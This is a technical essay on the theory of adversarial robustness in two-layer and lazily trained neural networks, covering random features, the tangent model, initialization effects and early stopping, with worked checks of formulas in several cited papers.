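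Each feature has variance 2, and two different features have covariance of about $2/d$. The sum of all $m$ features therefore has variance $2m+2m^2/d=2m(1+\rho)$, and its covariance with the target is $2bm$. The best multiple of the sum explains $(2bm)^2/(2m(1+\rho))$ of the target's variance of $2b^2d$, which is a share of $\rho/(1+\rho)$. The error is the remaining share, $1/(1+\rho)$. It falls slowly with width because each feature is a crude measurement of the target, and many are needed to average out their individual errors.

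For other targets and weight distributions, what matters is the alignment

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B\Gamma)}{\|B\|_F\|\Gamma\|_F},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the normalized error is

$$1-\alpha^2\,\frac{\rho g}{1+\rho g},\qquad g=d\,\|\Gamma\|_F^2,$$

where $g=1$ for weights without a preferred direction. Even at unlimited width an error of $1-\alpha^2$ remains, unless the random weights happen to favour exactly the directions that matter to the target.

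**The tangent model.** In the linearized network, moving the hidden weight $w_j$ by $a_j$ adds a multiple of $(w_j^\top x)(a_j^\top x)$ to the output. Training can choose $a_j$ freely but is stuck with the random $w_j$. If $m<d$, the hidden weights span only $m$ of the $d$ dimensions. Every product then has at least one factor inside that span, so the model can match all of $B$ except the block that pairs uncovered directions with each other. The average size of this block gives Ghorbani and colleagues' formula for the error when $\rho<1$,

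$$(1-\rho)^2(1-\beta)+(1-\rho)\beta,\qquad \beta=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B)^2}{d\,\|B\|_F^2}.$$

The error is zero for $\rho\ge1$. The number $\beta$ is 1 when $B$ is a multiple of the identity and close to 0 when a few directions dominate the target.

Under full training, the hidden weights are trained and the output weights are fixed at 1, so the network is $\sum_j(w_j^\top x)^2+c$. Its matrix can be any positive semidefinite matrix of rank at most $m$, and the best choice keeps the $m$ largest eigenvalues of $B$ and their eigenvectors. The error is the sum of the squares of the omitted eigenvalues, divided by the sum of the squares of all the eigenvalues.

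Ghorbani and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a fresh sample at every step finds weights that minimize the expected loss, in the limit of small steps and long training. Every local minimum of the expected loss is a global minimum. At any other point where the gradient is zero, the loss curves downward in some direction, and a randomly started run escapes along it.

The table gives normalized error, then normalized sensitivity, for hidden weights that start without a preferred direction. In the third column, the eigenvalues of $B$ follow an exponential distribution, as in Ghorbani and colleagues' simulations, which gives $\beta=1/2$.

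| Regime | $B$ a multiple of the identity, $\rho=1/2$ | The same target, $\rho=3$ | Exponential eigenvalues, $\rho=1/2$ | One direction only, $\rho=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.83, 0.17 | 1, 0 |
| Tangent model | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.375, 0.625 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Full training | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.03, 0.97 | 0, 1 |

When $B$ is a multiple of the identity, learning features doesn't help because all directions are equally important. Otherwise, the fully trained model learns the strongest directions and is more accurate than the tangent model at equal width. In the third column, with half as many hidden units as dimensions, it removes 97 percent of the error. It is also the most sensitive of the three models. The random features model in the last column has almost no sensitivity because it has learned almost nothing.

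### What the simulations covered

Dohmatob and Bietti simulated random features in 450 dimensions, drawing the hidden weights either without a preferred direction or with $\Gamma$ proportional to $B$. They also trained the hidden weights in the tangent model and in its lazy version, which keeps the initial function as a separate term. Those experiments used widths from 10 to 1,500, a million samples to approximate unlimited data, and five runs. They describe the match between theory and experiment as perfect.

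The second set of experiments used only targets with $B$ proportional to the identity. For these targets, the theory predicts that the tangent model's error falls from 0.98 at width 10 to zero at width 450, while its sensitivity rises from 0.02 to 1. The experiments are a fair test of those curves, but they can't detect a mistake in how a formula depends on $\beta$, because $\beta$ was 1 throughout.

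### What kind of trade-off is this?

Dohmatob and Bietti conclude that better accuracy always comes with worse robustness in these models. This is correct as a statement about the sensitivity of best fits, simply because a constant output is perfectly stable and a network's output must vary to follow a target that varies.

A function's error and normalized sensitivity can sum to less than 1. For example, the target multiplied by one half has an error of 0.25 and a normalized sensitivity of 0.25, while a half-width network has 0.5 for each. Regression minimizes only error, so it never stops at the halved target if the full target is available. The trade-off therefore describes where ordinary training ends up in each regime. A method that also penalized gradients could achieve both lower error and lower sensitivity.

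Lower sensitivity also need not mean lower adversarial risk. At radius $r$, a perfect network has an adversarial risk of about $2r^2$ times the target's variance, while a network that always outputs zero has a risk equal to that variance. At $r=0.1$, which is about 0.5 percent of a typical input's length in 450 dimensions, the perfect network's risk is 0.02 times the variance. The half-width network in the first column has half the sensitivity (in squared terms), but its ordinary error is already 0.5, and an attack can only increase it. The zero network has a lower risk than the perfect network only at radii above about 0.71, or 3.3 percent of the input's length.

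If we use the sign of the output to separate two classes, the differences between regimes largely disappear. For any centred quadratic function, the root mean square output divided by the root mean square gradient is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. This ratio roughly measures the flip distance, and it is the same for the untrained network, every trained network and the target. The size of the output varies between regimes, but the gradient varies in proportion.

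The sum of error and normalized sensitivity can change outside the quadratic setting. The variance of a polynomial of Gaussian inputs splits into uncorrelated parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the part of degree $k$ contributes $k$ times its variance to the mean squared gradient. If half of a target's variance is linear and half is cubic, a model that learns only the linear half has an error of 0.5 and a normalized sensitivity of $0.5/(0.5+1.5)=0.25$, which add up to 0.75.

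The activation can push the sum of error and sensitivity above 1. Dohmatob and Bietti state that the sum equals 1 for random features with general activations, but at finite width their formulas imply this only for special cases such as the quadratic. With $\sigma(t)=(t^2-1)+(t^3-3t)$, $\rho=1$ and $B$ proportional to the identity, those formulas give an error of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.26, for a sum of 1.06. The cubic terms don't help to fit the target, but they add to the gradient. As the width grows, they average out and the sum returns to 1.

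Quadratic networks remain popular because they show feature learning in a solvable form. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) analysed a newer model of this type, also with a quadratic target, and the two-layer network again outperformed linear and kernel methods. More than one calculation therefore supports the accuracy advantage of feature learning. Ghorbani and colleagues expect this advantage to extend to networks wider than $d$ when the target has cubic or higher terms, which the tangent model can't fit at any fixed ratio $\rho$.

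### When does full training raise sensitivity?

The untrained network in this model has random output weights with variance $1/m$. Averaged over these weights, its squared sensitivity is 4 times the mean of $\|w_j\|^4$, or about 4. The target's squared sensitivity is $4\|B\|_F^2$, so the network's normalized sensitivity is about $1/\|B\|_F^2$. Its normalized error is about $1+1/\|B\|_F^2$, because its output is unrelated to the target and adds to the error. The normalized error and sensitivity don't sum to 1 here because an untrained network isn't a best fit.

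Full training with at least $d$ hidden units brings the normalized sensitivity to 1. Training therefore increases sensitivity if $\|B\|_F^2$ is above about 1 and reduces it if $\|B\|_F^2$ is smaller. This means sensitivity rises when the target's outputs vary more than the random function's did. For narrower networks, only the eigenvalues that the network keeps count toward this threshold.

Dohmatob and Bietti simulated one target at this threshold and one far below it, drawing the random weights from the same distribution for both. The first target has $B=I/\sqrt d$, so $\|B\|_F^2=1$ and the untrained network is about as sensitive as the target. They call this case a small initialization. In the large-initialization case, the target has $B=I/d$, so $\|B\|_F^2=1/d=1/450$ and the untrained network's normalized sensitivity is about 450.

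The fully trained network has output weights of 1 instead of random ones, so the comparison does not show how training changes a single network. If a network with output weights of 1 started from the same hidden weights, its terms would add up instead of partly cancelling, and its initial squared sensitivity would be about $4m(1+\rho)$. For $m=d=450$ that is 3,600, compared with 4 for the network with random output weights. Training this network would lower its sensitivity unless $\|B\|_F^2$ exceeded 900.

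### Two formulas that fail the check

The sum of 1 reveals two errors in the paper's results for random features and the tangent model. Both remain in the version Dohmatob and Bietti posted in July 2022, whose numbering this section uses.

Corollary 5.1 gives the sensitivity of random features with a quadratic activation. For $B$ proportional to the identity and weights without a preferred direction, it reduces to $(\rho/(\rho+2))^2$. That is 0.04 at $\rho=1/2$ and 0.36 at $\rho=3$, where the identity requires 0.33 and 0.75. Theorem 5.1, from which the corollary should follow, gives the correct $\rho/(1+\rho)$. The proof of the corollary drops one of two terms in the numerator, and the final formula has $2/m$ where the calculation leads to $1/m$. With both repaired, the normalized sensitivity is

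$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B\Gamma)^2}{(1/m+\|\Gamma\|_F^2)\,\|B\|_F^2}.$$

The versions in the theorem and the corollary agree in the limit of very large width but differ at finite width, so the finite-width simulations can't have matched both.

The mistake in Theorem 6.1, on the tangent model, is easier to see in a small case. Take $d=2$ and a single hidden weight along the first axis. The model can then produce any symmetric matrix whose lower right entry is zero. Let the target and its best fit be

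$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of $B$ sum to 4 and those of $G$ to 3, so the normalized sensitivity is 0.75. The one missing entry gives an error of 0.25.

The proof in the appendix uses a different matrix. It takes half of the covered rows of $B$ and adds half of the covered columns. The upper left entry lies in both, so it comes out whole, but each off-diagonal entry lies in only one of them and comes out halved:

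$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1/2\\1/2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix's squared entries sum to 1.5, which gives a sensitivity of 0.375. Its error is also 0.375, worse than the 0.25 the model can reach, so it isn't the best fit.

The same slip in high dimensions leads to the printed formula, which for $\rho\le1$ is $(\rho+\rho^2)/2+(\rho-\rho^2)\beta/2$. At $\rho=1/2$ and $\beta$ close to 0 it gives 0.375, but the correct value is again 0.75. The correct formula is one minus the error formula from Ghorbani and colleagues. The printed and correct formulas agree when $\beta=1$, because a multiple of the identity has no off-diagonal entries to halve, and when $\rho\ge1$, because there are no uncovered directions. The simulations used $\beta=1$, so they could not have revealed the difference. The tangent model is still no more sensitive than the target, so the qualitative conclusion holds. But for targets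 with a few dominant directions, the printed formula makes the tangent model look much more robust than it is.

### Does the initial function add sensitivity to a lazily trained network?

The lazily trained network is the sum of the initial function and a tangent-model correction. According to the paper's Theorem 6.2, the initial function leaves the error unchanged but adds its entire sensitivity to the trained network's. In the large-initialization setting with $m\ge d$, the trained network would therefore have zero error and a normalized sensitivity of about 450.

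These two values can't both be right. If the mean squared difference between two quadratic functions is zero, they are the same function and have the same gradient, so zero error implies a normalized sensitivity of exactly 1.

In the tangent model, the correction can cancel the initial function exactly. The initial function is $\sum_jz_j(w_j^\top x)^2$ and the correction has the form $2\sum_j(w_j^\top x)(a_j^\top x)$, so choosing $a_j=-z_jw_j/2$ makes the correction equal to minus the initial function. This works at every width, including $m<d$. At the optimum, lazy training therefore ends at the same function whether or not we include the initial term.

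The proof in the appendix measures the sensitivity of the correction alone, without adding the initial function back. The difference shows in a network with one input, one hidden unit and no offsets, where the target is $2x^2$, the hidden weight is 1 and the random output weight is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. The network starts at $0.5x^2$ or $-0.5x^2$, so the correction has to be $1.5x^2$ or $2.5x^2$. The average of the correction's squared coefficients is $(2.25+6.25)/2=4.25$, which is the target's 4 plus the initial function's 0.25, the same sum as in the theorem. But the trained network is $2x^2$ in both cases.

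So the theorem describes how large the correction must be (once the tangent-model term is also fixed), and the trained network's own sensitivity doesn't contain the extra term. The simulations appeared to confirm the extra term, most likely because they also measured the gradient of the correction alone. Finite data is an unlikely explanation, because a quadratic function in 450 dimensions has 101,475 separate coefficients in its symmetric matrix, and a million noiseless samples are enough to determine them. Incomplete training doesn't fit well either. Any part of the initial function that survives training is itself a quadratic function unrelated to the target, so on average it adds the same normalized amount to the error as to the sensitivity, but Dohmatob and Bietti report extra sensitivity without extra error.

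Their treatment of random features, in another appendix, is consistent with cancellation. They start from random output weights and add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the distance those weights move. The penalty represents early stopping at a time proportional to $1/\lambda$. The initial function disappears completely at $\lambda=0$ and partly at intermediate values, while a very large $\lambda$ leaves the network untrained. For the quadratic activation, $\lambda=2$ preserves about half of the initial output weights in most directions. This leaves about a quarter of the initial function's squared sensitivity and adds roughly $0.25/\|B\|_F^2$ to both the normalized error and the normalized sensitivity.

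In this model, the initial function can harm a trained network only when training does not reach the optimum on the full distribution, for example because of early stopping, a penalty or a finite training set.

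## How much of the untrained network's vulnerability survives training?

With unlimited data, the initial function disappears once lazy training reaches its optimum. A finite training set fixes the output at only $n$ inputs, so part of the initial function can remain at other inputs. We can calculate this part exactly in the lazy regime.

### What lazy training leaves behind

Let $X$ stand for the $n$ training inputs and $Y$ for their labels, and take half the mean squared error as the loss. With a fixed kernel, gradient flow becomes

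$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x)=-\frac1n K(x,X)\big(f_t(X)-Y\big),$$

where $K(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. Applying this equation to the training inputs themselves gives

$$f_t(X)-Y=e^{-tK(X,X)/n}\big(f_0(X)-Y\big),$$

so the training errors shrink exponentially if the matrix $K(X,X)$ is invertible. Substituting them into the equation for a general $x$ and integrating over time gives

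$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-tK(X,X)/n}\big)\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

After long training the exponential vanishes, and the terms rearrange to

$$f_\infty(x)=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}Y+\Big[f_0(x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

The term with $Y$ is the function that training would reach if it started from the zero function. The bracket is the initial function minus the kernel's reconstruction of it from its values on the training inputs. The reconstruction is exact at each training input, so the bracket is zero there, but its gradient is generally nonzero because $n$ output values don't determine the slopes in $d$ dimensions. A network can therefore fit a training example perfectly and still keep most of its untrained gradient at that example.

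A linear model $f(x)=w^\top x$ shows the effect on robustness. Its kernel is $K(x,x')=x^\top x'$, and the bracket is $w_\perp^\top x$, where $w_\perp$ is the part of the initial weight vector orthogonal to all training inputs. Consider an example with $d=10{,}000$, initial weights of variance $1/d$, and $n=1{,}000$ Gaussian inputs with random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The training inputs span a tenth of the dimensions, so $w_\perp$ has length $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$. Training from zero weights gives a solution whose gradient has length about 0.33. Whether training starts from zero or random weights, the model outputs exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on the training inputs, but the flip distance at those inputs is 3.0 from a zero start and only 1.0 from a random start. For inputs of length 100, these distances are 3 percent and 1 percent of the input length. With 10,000 or more such inputs, the data would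 span every direction and nothing of the initial function would remain.

In a nonlinear network, training can remove a larger share of the initial function's output than of its gradient. For a wide random ReLU network on standard Gaussian inputs, the constant and linear parts of the initial function account for 82 percent of its mean squared output but only half of its mean squared gradient. If training removes exactly these parts and leaves the curved remainder, the root mean square output of the initial function falls from 0.71 to 0.30, but its root mean square gradient falls only from 0.71 to 0.50.

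### Starting from the zero function

The bracket vanishes if $f_0$ is zero everywhere. The paired hidden units that Chizat and colleagues used achieve this for two-layer networks. Mirror initialization does the same for any architecture. It takes two copies of a network with identical random weights and uses

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(f^{(1)}(x)-f^{(2)}(x)\big).$$

At the start, the two copies' outputs cancel, and so do their gradients with respect to the input. The network can still learn because the same training error moves the two copies in opposite directions. The factor $1/\sqrt2$ keeps the tangent kernel equal to that of a single copy, so mirroring removes the initial function without changing how a lazy network learns. It also doubles the number of weights. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed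 this construction, called antisymmetrical initialization, and proved that a random non-zero initial output increases the error on new data.

Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, determined the size of that increase for wide ReLU networks. They observed that lazy training from $f_0$ towards a target $f_\star$ has the same error as training from zero towards $f_\star-f_0$. (Their printed closed-form solution omits $t$ from the exponent and reverses a sign, but the equivalence follows from the flow equation.) In effect, the network has to learn its own random initial function from the training data to cancel it.

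This initial function is hard to learn because it is rough. Lazy training learns the kernel's eigenfunctions at speeds proportional to their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. A function with coefficients $c_i$ in these eigenfunctions has relative smoothness $s$ if $\sum_i c_i^2/\lambda_i^{a}$ is finite for every $a$ below $s$ and infinite for every $a$ above it. Chen and colleagues proved that the initial function's relative smoothness is only $3/(d+1)$, and that subtracting it makes even a very smooth target equally rough. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere and noisy labels, they proved that the squared error therefore falls no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, even if training stops at the best time.

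The table shows how many times more data the network needs to halve its squared error, for a target of relative smoothness 1. The figures follow from the rates alone and ignore constants.

| Input dimension | Random initial function | Mirror initialization |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.8 |
| 784 | $10^{79}$ | 4.0 |

These results concern ordinary error, which adversarial risk can never fall below.

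In experiments with artificial data in 5 and 10 dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that the error did fall more slowly with a random initial function than with mirror initialization. But the figure for 784 dimensions can't describe practical networks, because people routinely train randomly initialized networks on 784-pixel images with good results. Chen and colleagues estimated that the targets in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST have a smoothness well above $3/(d+1)$, so under the theory random initialization should ruin performance on them. They conclude that lazy theory can't fully explain why real networks perform well.

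### One gradient step still works after lazy training

In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) extended the single-step attack on random networks to every network close enough to its initialization. They used the two-layer ReLU network of Bubeck and colleagues, but with inputs of length 1 and hidden weights of variance 1, and trained only the hidden weights. A network is lazy if each hidden weight vector lies within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its random starting point, for some constant $C_0$.

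For any given input, with high probability, one step along the gradient, with length of order $1/\sqrt d$, flips the sign of the output for all such networks at once. The theorem therefore applies regardless of how training chose the weights or how accurate the network is. It also covers adversarial training that stays in the region, which conflicts with an assumption in earlier work. Multiplying all hidden weights by the same positive number doesn't change any predicted class, so the theorem also covers networks that such a rescaling would bring into the region.

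A corollary is that the robust error is at least 0.9 at a radius of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. Robust error is the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the given radius leads to a wrong prediction. If the theorem fails for any given input with probability at most $\gamma$, the expected share of inputs on which it fails is at most $\gamma$. By Markov's inequality, this share exceeds 0.1 with probability at most $10\gamma$. On the remaining inputs, the prediction is either already wrong or becomes wrong when the perturbation flips its sign.

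The proof bounds the same three quantities as the proof for random networks, but also accounts for the weight changes. For example, if $d=10{,}000$, $m=1{,}000{,}000$ and $C_0=1$, each hidden weight vector has length about 100 and can move by up to 0.001.

- **The output stays small.** Each of the $m$ units changes its term by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$ before the factor $1/\sqrt m$, so the total changes by at most $m\cdot C_0/m=C_0=1$. The initial output is below 1.4 in absolute value for 95 percent of random networks, so the trained output is below 2.4.
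- **The gradient stays large.** Its initial length is about $0.71\sqrt d=71$. The shifts of the weight vectors change it by at most 1. Units that switch on or off matter more, but a unit can switch only if its hidden sum started within 0.001 of zero. About 0.08 percent of units did, and switching all of them changes the gradient by about 3.
- **The gradient hardly changes along the step.** With a gradient of at least 66, the attacker needs a step of about 0.04. Judging by a random network, such a step changes the gradient by roughly 15 percent, so a slightly longer step still flips the sign.

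The printed proof treats the set of switching units as independent of the random weights. This isn't quite justified, because which units switch during training could depend on those weights. The conclusion still holds, because even the worst possible set changes the gradient by less than 4 in the example and adds only a constant in general, which is small compared with $\sqrt d$.

The proof depends on the gradient of the initial function, which weight changes this small can't cancel. The result does not apply to mirrored networks, because mirror initialization removes that gradient and its paired weights violate the theorem's assumption of independence.

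### How far does the theorem reach?

The theorem requires a width of at least $d^{2.4}$ and at most $\exp(d^{0.24})$, up to constants. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and with those constants set to 1, the width would have to be at least 8.8 million and at most 141. No width can satisfy both limits until $d$ reaches about 3 million, the number of coordinates in a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The network would then need about $3.5\times10^{15}$ hidden units.

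The constants restrict the theorem further. When $C_0=1$, one term in the bound on the gradient's change is $327\,d^{1/4}$, which falls below the guaranteed gradient length of $\sqrt d/4$ only when $d$ exceeds about $3\times10^{12}$. The theorem therefore describes the limit of large $d$, and its relevance to networks of ordinary size depends on experiments.

Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with 12,665 images for training and 2,115 for testing. They shrank the images to obtain input dimensions from 25 to 784 and trained networks with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hidden units. They stopped training if any hidden weight vector left the permitted radius, with $C_0$ between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1 percent, but the gradient still grew roughly as $\sqrt d$, and the smallest successful gradient step, relative to the input's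 length, shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt d$. Both rates match the theorem's predictions, although its guarantee does not apply at these widths and dimensions.

They also trained networks on perturbed images and moved the weights back into the permitted region after every update. With 1,000 hidden units and $C_0=10$, the networks resisted perturbations shorter than about $5/\sqrt d$, but their accuracy fell to zero just above that length. For full-size images the threshold is 0.18, or 18 percent of the input's length. The scaling with $d$ matches the theorem, but a change of that size is noticeable.

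Networks can become more robust when their weights are allowed to move further from initialization. In 784 dimensions, with perturbations of length 0.2, Wang and colleagues limited this movement to a radius of $C_0/\sqrt m$ and found a sharp transition at $C_0 \approx 25$. Below this value, accuracy on perturbed images quickly fell to zero, while slightly above it, training could produce networks that resisted all the attacks. The smallest successful perturbation also grew with $C_0$ under standard training.

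Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. At a width of 100,000, a radius of $25/\sqrt m$ is 0.08, and only about 6 percent of hidden units start close enough to zero to switch between active and inactive on a given input. The share is smaller in wider networks, so one could cross this threshold while its kernel stays almost fixed.

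The size of $C_0$ relative to $\sqrt d$ probably matters more than laziness itself. About half of the hidden units are active on any input, so moving their weights can change the gradient by up to $C_0/2$. The initial gradient has length about 20 when $d=784$. Canceling it completely at one input would take a $C_0$ of around 40, and partial cancellation needs less, so a transition at 25 is plausible. The theorem assumes that $C_0$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, which rules out cancellation in high dimensions. The theorem also doesn't settle what happens when a lazy network fits noisy labels exactly, a case that *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) describes as still largely unexplored.

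### Directions that the data never reach

Some of the initial weights can survive any amount of training, even when the network learns features. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) showed this for data confined to a subspace.

The loss on an example $x_i$ depends on a hidden weight vector $w_j$ only through the product $w_j^\top x_i$, so its gradient with respect to $w_j$ is a multiple of $x_i$. Every update is therefore a linear combination of training inputs. If all training inputs lie in a subspace of $d-\ell$ dimensions, the part of $w_j$ orthogonal to the subspace never changes. This doesn't depend on the width, the learning rate or how far the rest of the weights move.

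The orthogonal parts also have no effect on the outputs during training. At the end they are still independent Gaussian vectors, unrelated to anything the network has learned. For an input in the subspace that activates $k$ of the $m$ hidden units, the gradient's component orthogonal to the subspace is a sum of $k$ such vectors with random signs. Melamed and colleagues used hidden weights of variance $1/d$ and fixed output weights of $\pm1/\sqrt m$, which gives this component a length of about

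$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{d}}.$$

They proved that the true length is at least $1/\sqrt2$ times this value and at most $\sqrt2$ times this value, each with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$.

For example, suppose we project MNIST images onto a 32-dimensional subspace and feed them to the network as vectors with 784 coordinates. Then $\ell=752$, and with half the units active the orthogonal gradient has length 0.69. The untrained network's full gradient had length 0.71, so nearly all of it remains after training. Testing on images from the same subspace can't detect the orthogonal gradient, because those images all have the same orthogonal coordinates.

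Training helps somewhat, because it raises the output while the gradient orthogonal to the data stays about the same. The logistic loss that Melamed and colleagues used falls to 0.01 when the output on the correct side reaches about 4.6. To first order, the flip distance in those orthogonal directions is then $4.6/0.69\approx6.7$, compared with about 1 before training. An input of length 28 would have to move 24 percent of its length instead of 4 percent.

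A large gradient at one point doesn't prove that a perturbation of this length succeeds. Melamed and colleagues therefore also constructed an explicit perturbation. It points along the sum of the hidden weights' orthogonal parts, with signs opposite to those of the output weights if the attacker wants to lower the output. Its direction is the same for every input in the subspace. The gradient would be a riskier direction, since it ignores inactive units, and some of these might switch on and oppose the change. If the output is $f(x)$ and $k'$ active units have output weights of the sign the attacker needs, the length of the perturbation is at most

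$$8\sqrt2\,|f(x)|\,\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell}.$$

The proof that the attack succeeds requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which restricts it to narrow networks. It allows at most three hidden units in the MNIST example, and about 200 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, even if nearly all directions are orthogonal to the data. It never covers networks with more hidden units than input dimensions. Melamed and colleagues attribute the restriction to their proof technique. The result on gradients holds at any width, so for over-parameterized networks the theorem establishes a large orthogonal gradient but not a successful attack.

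Real images lie fairly close to a subspace, but not exactly in one. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, contain 95 percent of the variance. In CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 do. Training changes the weights slowly in the remaining directions because the images vary little along them. In the linear model, the initial weight along a principal direction with variance $s^2$ decays as $e^{-s^2t}$. A direction with a thousandth of the leading direction's variance therefore takes a thousand times as long to lose its random initial weight, and training may well stop before then.

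### Shrinking what remains

If the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$ instead of $1/\sqrt d$, the orthogonal gradient has length at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$ with the same high probability. Dividing the initial hidden weights by 10 divides this bound by 10. With $\beta=1/(d\sqrt2)$, the orthogonal gradient has length at most $1/\sqrt d$. For an output of 1, the first-order flip distance in these directions is then at least $\sqrt d$, which is comparable to the length of the input.

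An $L_2$ penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2\sum_j\|w_j\|^2$ on the hidden weights has the same effect during training. Only the penalty changes the weights in the orthogonal directions, so each step of size $\eta$ multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$, and $T$ steps multiply the bound by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.001$, the orthogonal weights fall to a tenth of their initial size after about 23,000 steps. Reaching the bound of $1/\sqrt d$ for $d=784$ takes about 37,000 steps. Inside the subspace, the data can counteract the penalty, so the network can still fit the labels.

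*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that also grows with the size of the initial weights. The paper mainly concerns graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a citation graph, but it extends the analysis to ordinary deep networks. In experiments with several models and attacks, the choice of initialization changed robustness by up to 50 percent.

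Ennadir and colleagues also infer from their bound that more training epochs make a network more vulnerable, but the bound doesn't support this. Each layer contributes a factor that doubles with every epoch, so it grows about $10^{30}$-fold over 100 epochs. They mention a slower-growing version for small learning rates, but in both cases only the upper limit grows. Their analysis assumes the weights converge to a fixed optimum, so the actual weights don't grow indefinitely. The experiments are better evidence for the effect of initialization than the bound is.

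Robustness may depend on the balance of the initial weights across layers as well as their overall scale. For deep linear networks with equal input and output dimensions, *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) reports that initial weights of balanced size across layers lead to the solutions most robust to noise. That analysis covers only random noise in the inputs and weights, which is much less harmful than an adversarial perturbation of the same length.

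Melamed and colleagues tested which perturbations smaller initial weights protect against. They trained three-layer networks on two datasets with 784 coordinates, one of random points on a 28-dimensional sphere and one of MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's initial weights by various factors and attacked 200 points in each dataset. With smaller initial weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks orthogonal to the data subspace needed larger perturbations. Attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected, because training itself shapes the gradient there.

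## What happens when a lazily trained network is trained for longer?

Mirror initialization removes the initial function, so any vulnerability in a mirrored lazy network comes from the labels it fits. The longer it trains, the more of the noise in those labels it learns. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) proved that stopping training at the right time keeps the network's adversarial risk within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee. They also proved that if training continues until the network interpolates noisy labels, its adversarial risk grows without limit as the number of examples increases.

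In their setting, the inputs are spread over the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ without large gaps or concentrations, and each label is $f_\star(x)$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The dimension $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows. Adversarial risk here measures how far the output at the worst point within radius $r$ of $x$ is from the noiseless value $f_\star(x)$.

### The best adversarial risk that any method can reach

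Suppose we know only that the target has smoothness $s$, which roughly means that its derivatives up to order $s$ have a bounded mean square. In the worst case over such targets, the best achievable adversarial risk is of order

$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

The second term is the ordinary error from learning from noisy data, and it remains when $r=0$. To estimate $f_\star(x)$, one can average the labels within distance $h$ of $x$. There are about $nh^d$ of them, so averaging reduces the noise variance to $\sigma^2/(nh^d)$. But the target also varies within that distance, which adds a squared error of about $h^{2s}$ (for $s$ above 1, this requires fitting a local polynomial instead of averaging). The two errors are about equal at $h=n^{-1/(2s+d)}$, and substituting this value gives the second term.

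The first term arises because the target changes when the input moves, so even a perfect copy of a target with a slope of order 1 has an adversarial risk of order $r^2$. Rougher targets can change faster. For example, $\sqrt{|x|}$ changes by 0.1 between 0 and 0.01. Peng and Yang had already found the same rate for a related class of smooth functions in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025).

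For $n=10{,}000$, $d=2$ and $s=1.5$, ignoring constants, the error from learning with finite data is 0.004, and an attack of radius 0.1 adds 0.01. More data would reduce only the 0.004.

### Why stopping early works

According to the explicit solution for lazy training, by time $t$ the network has fitted a share $1-e^{-t\mu}$ of the labels' component along an eigenvector of $K(X,X)/n$ with eigenvalue $\mu$. This share is almost 100 percent if $\mu=10/t$ and about 10 percent if $\mu=0.1/t$. Stopping at time $t$ therefore filters out the directions whose eigenvalues are well below $1/t$.

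Hou and colleagues showed that the functions available to a deep ReLU network's tangent kernel are those of smoothness $(d+1)/2$. This implies that the $j$th eigenvalue is of order $j^{-(d+1)/d}$, so by time $t$ the network has fitted about $t^{d/(d+1)}$ directions. Their stopping time is

$$t=n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)},$$

which is about 250 in the example. By then the network has fitted about 40 of the 10,000 directions. Each fitted direction lets in about $\sigma^2/n$ of noise, so the total is $0.004\,\sigma^2$, in line with the optimal rate.

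The filter limits sensitivity even more strongly than ordinary error. Directions with small eigenvalues correspond to functions that oscillate over short distances, about $j^{-1/d}$ for the $j$th direction, so the same amount of noise produces a much steeper gradient there. The network learns these fragile features last, after the smooth, more robust ones. Going from 40 fitted directions to all 10,000 increases the noise in the output about 250-fold and, in two dimensions, increases the noise in the squared gradient about $250^2$-fold, or 62,500-fold.

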